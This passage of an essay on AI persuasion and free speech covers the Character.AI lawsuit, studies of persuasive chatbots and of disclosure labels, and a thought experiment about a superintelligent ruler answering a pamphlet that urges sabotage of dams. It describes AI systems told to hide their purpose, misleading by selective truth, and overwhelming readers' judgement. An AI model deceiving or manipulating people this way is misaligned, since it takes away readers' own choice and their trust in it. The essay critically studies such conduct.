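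An American judge came closer to that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the app Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company invoked its users' right to receive speech, a version of listener autonomy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that it could rely on those rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

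Norton's approach suggests that Conway's doubt won't settle many cases. She argues that American theories of free speech mostly justify protecting speech by its value to listeners, who can learn from a machine as well as from a person. But if a machine's speech is protected for the sake of listeners, the government may also protect them from the machine's deceptions, a protection that listeners like a vulnerable boy or a psychotic man need most.

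The ruler has less excuse than either chatbot, and it can't claim, as a careless author can, that it didn't foresee the harm. Suppose the ruler's reply describes the drowning of the villages so vividly that a villager burns down the shop that printed the pamphlet. The villager is responsible for the fire, but the ruler knew he would set it and could have written a less vivid reply.

If the ruler defends its letters as respecting people because readers remain free to disagree, it must also accept that defense for the pamphlet. It can't say that readers choose for themselves when they stay at home but are the author's victims when they buy dynamite.

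### Conditions for an acceptable reply

Four conditions might keep the ruler's counter-speech from becoming another way of controlling what people think.

**Truth.** The ruler should not lie, and it doesn't need to lie to persuade. David Rand, who worked on several of the 2025 experiments, says in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) that lies are no more compelling than the truth. Since people rarely notice false claims, they have to rely on the speaker's honesty. But true statements can also mislead. Suppose engineers expect the reservoir to fill with silt in fifteen years, after which the company will remove the dam anyway. A ruler that left this out because it made the dam sound useless would be telling the truth but still choosing the reader's conclusion for him. It should volunteer facts that count against its own case if he would want to know them.

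**Disclosure.** Norton proposes that the law should be able to make speakers reveal when a machine produced their words. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, and it made practically no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When they also showed people the chatbot's purpose and instructions, including the instruction to hide that purpose, the shift in opinion fell by half, to 6.3 points. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61 percent of shoppers chose a promoted product without disclosure, compared with 55.5 percent of those who saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the AI would promote some products. That difference could easily be chance. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments during three national elections in which a chatbot made some people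 warmer towards a candidate they had opposed, even though they knew it would try to persuade them.

Some persuasion should still work after disclosure, because a good argument is still good when you know why somebody is making it. The drop to 6.3 points doesn't show that the lost half of the effect was manipulation, since suspicious people reject good reasons too. Disclosure matters because it lets people decide how suspicious to be. The ruler's disclosure should include publishing every letter, so that the father can compare his with the angler's and ask why his has a photograph and the angler's doesn't.

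**Rival sources.** People need someone to tell them what the ruler has left out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone could use the most persuasive AI, its makers could tilt a debate by choosing which positions it will argue for. A critic that the ruler built and could switch off would therefore be a poor rival. An independent critic of similar ability would be much better, but it might also be very good at recruiting people to blow up dams. The ruler doesn't have to provide help with recruitment, because leaving the pamphlet alone is different from giving its author superhuman help with writing. A critic could check the ruler's figures and attack its river policy without urging anyone to blow up a dam.

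Rivals can mislead people as well. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report an experiment on 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's mistakes about economics when they thought it was politically biased. A rival could therefore make an honest ruler less persuasive just by calling it biased. The ruler must allow this, because people couldn't trust its record if it could silence its critics.

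**Freedom to refuse.** The reader should be able to throw the letter away unopened, and to tell the ruler to stop writing, without losing anything. The experiments are little help in estimating how often people would do this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for instance, required everyone to chat for at least two rounds. The man who has already bought dynamite is probably among the first to refuse. The ruler then has to rely on its guards, which is a real drawback of this condition.

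Under a milder policy, the ruler would answer questions but not campaign. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which talking to an AI increased their political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Villagers and engineers could write the replies, as Howard thinks ordinary people should, and ask the ruler for figures when they needed them.

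A ruler could meet these conditions by being truthful, open about its aims, surrounded by critics and easy to ignore, and still overwhelm anyone who agreed to listen. Limiting how much and how fast it writes might help, since AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The ruler could send one letter of ordinary length and then wait for an answer. This would give the reader the time that Tsai thinks people need, though a superintelligence might still be very persuasive in one page.

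If a thousand people were about to attack a thousand dams, the ruler might be tempted to drop all these conditions and write whatever would stop them. Strauss's comparison with lying suggests that doing so would need as strong a justification as a ban. It might even need a stronger one, because people can campaign against a public ban, but recipients of an irresistible letter will probably believe they changed their own minds.
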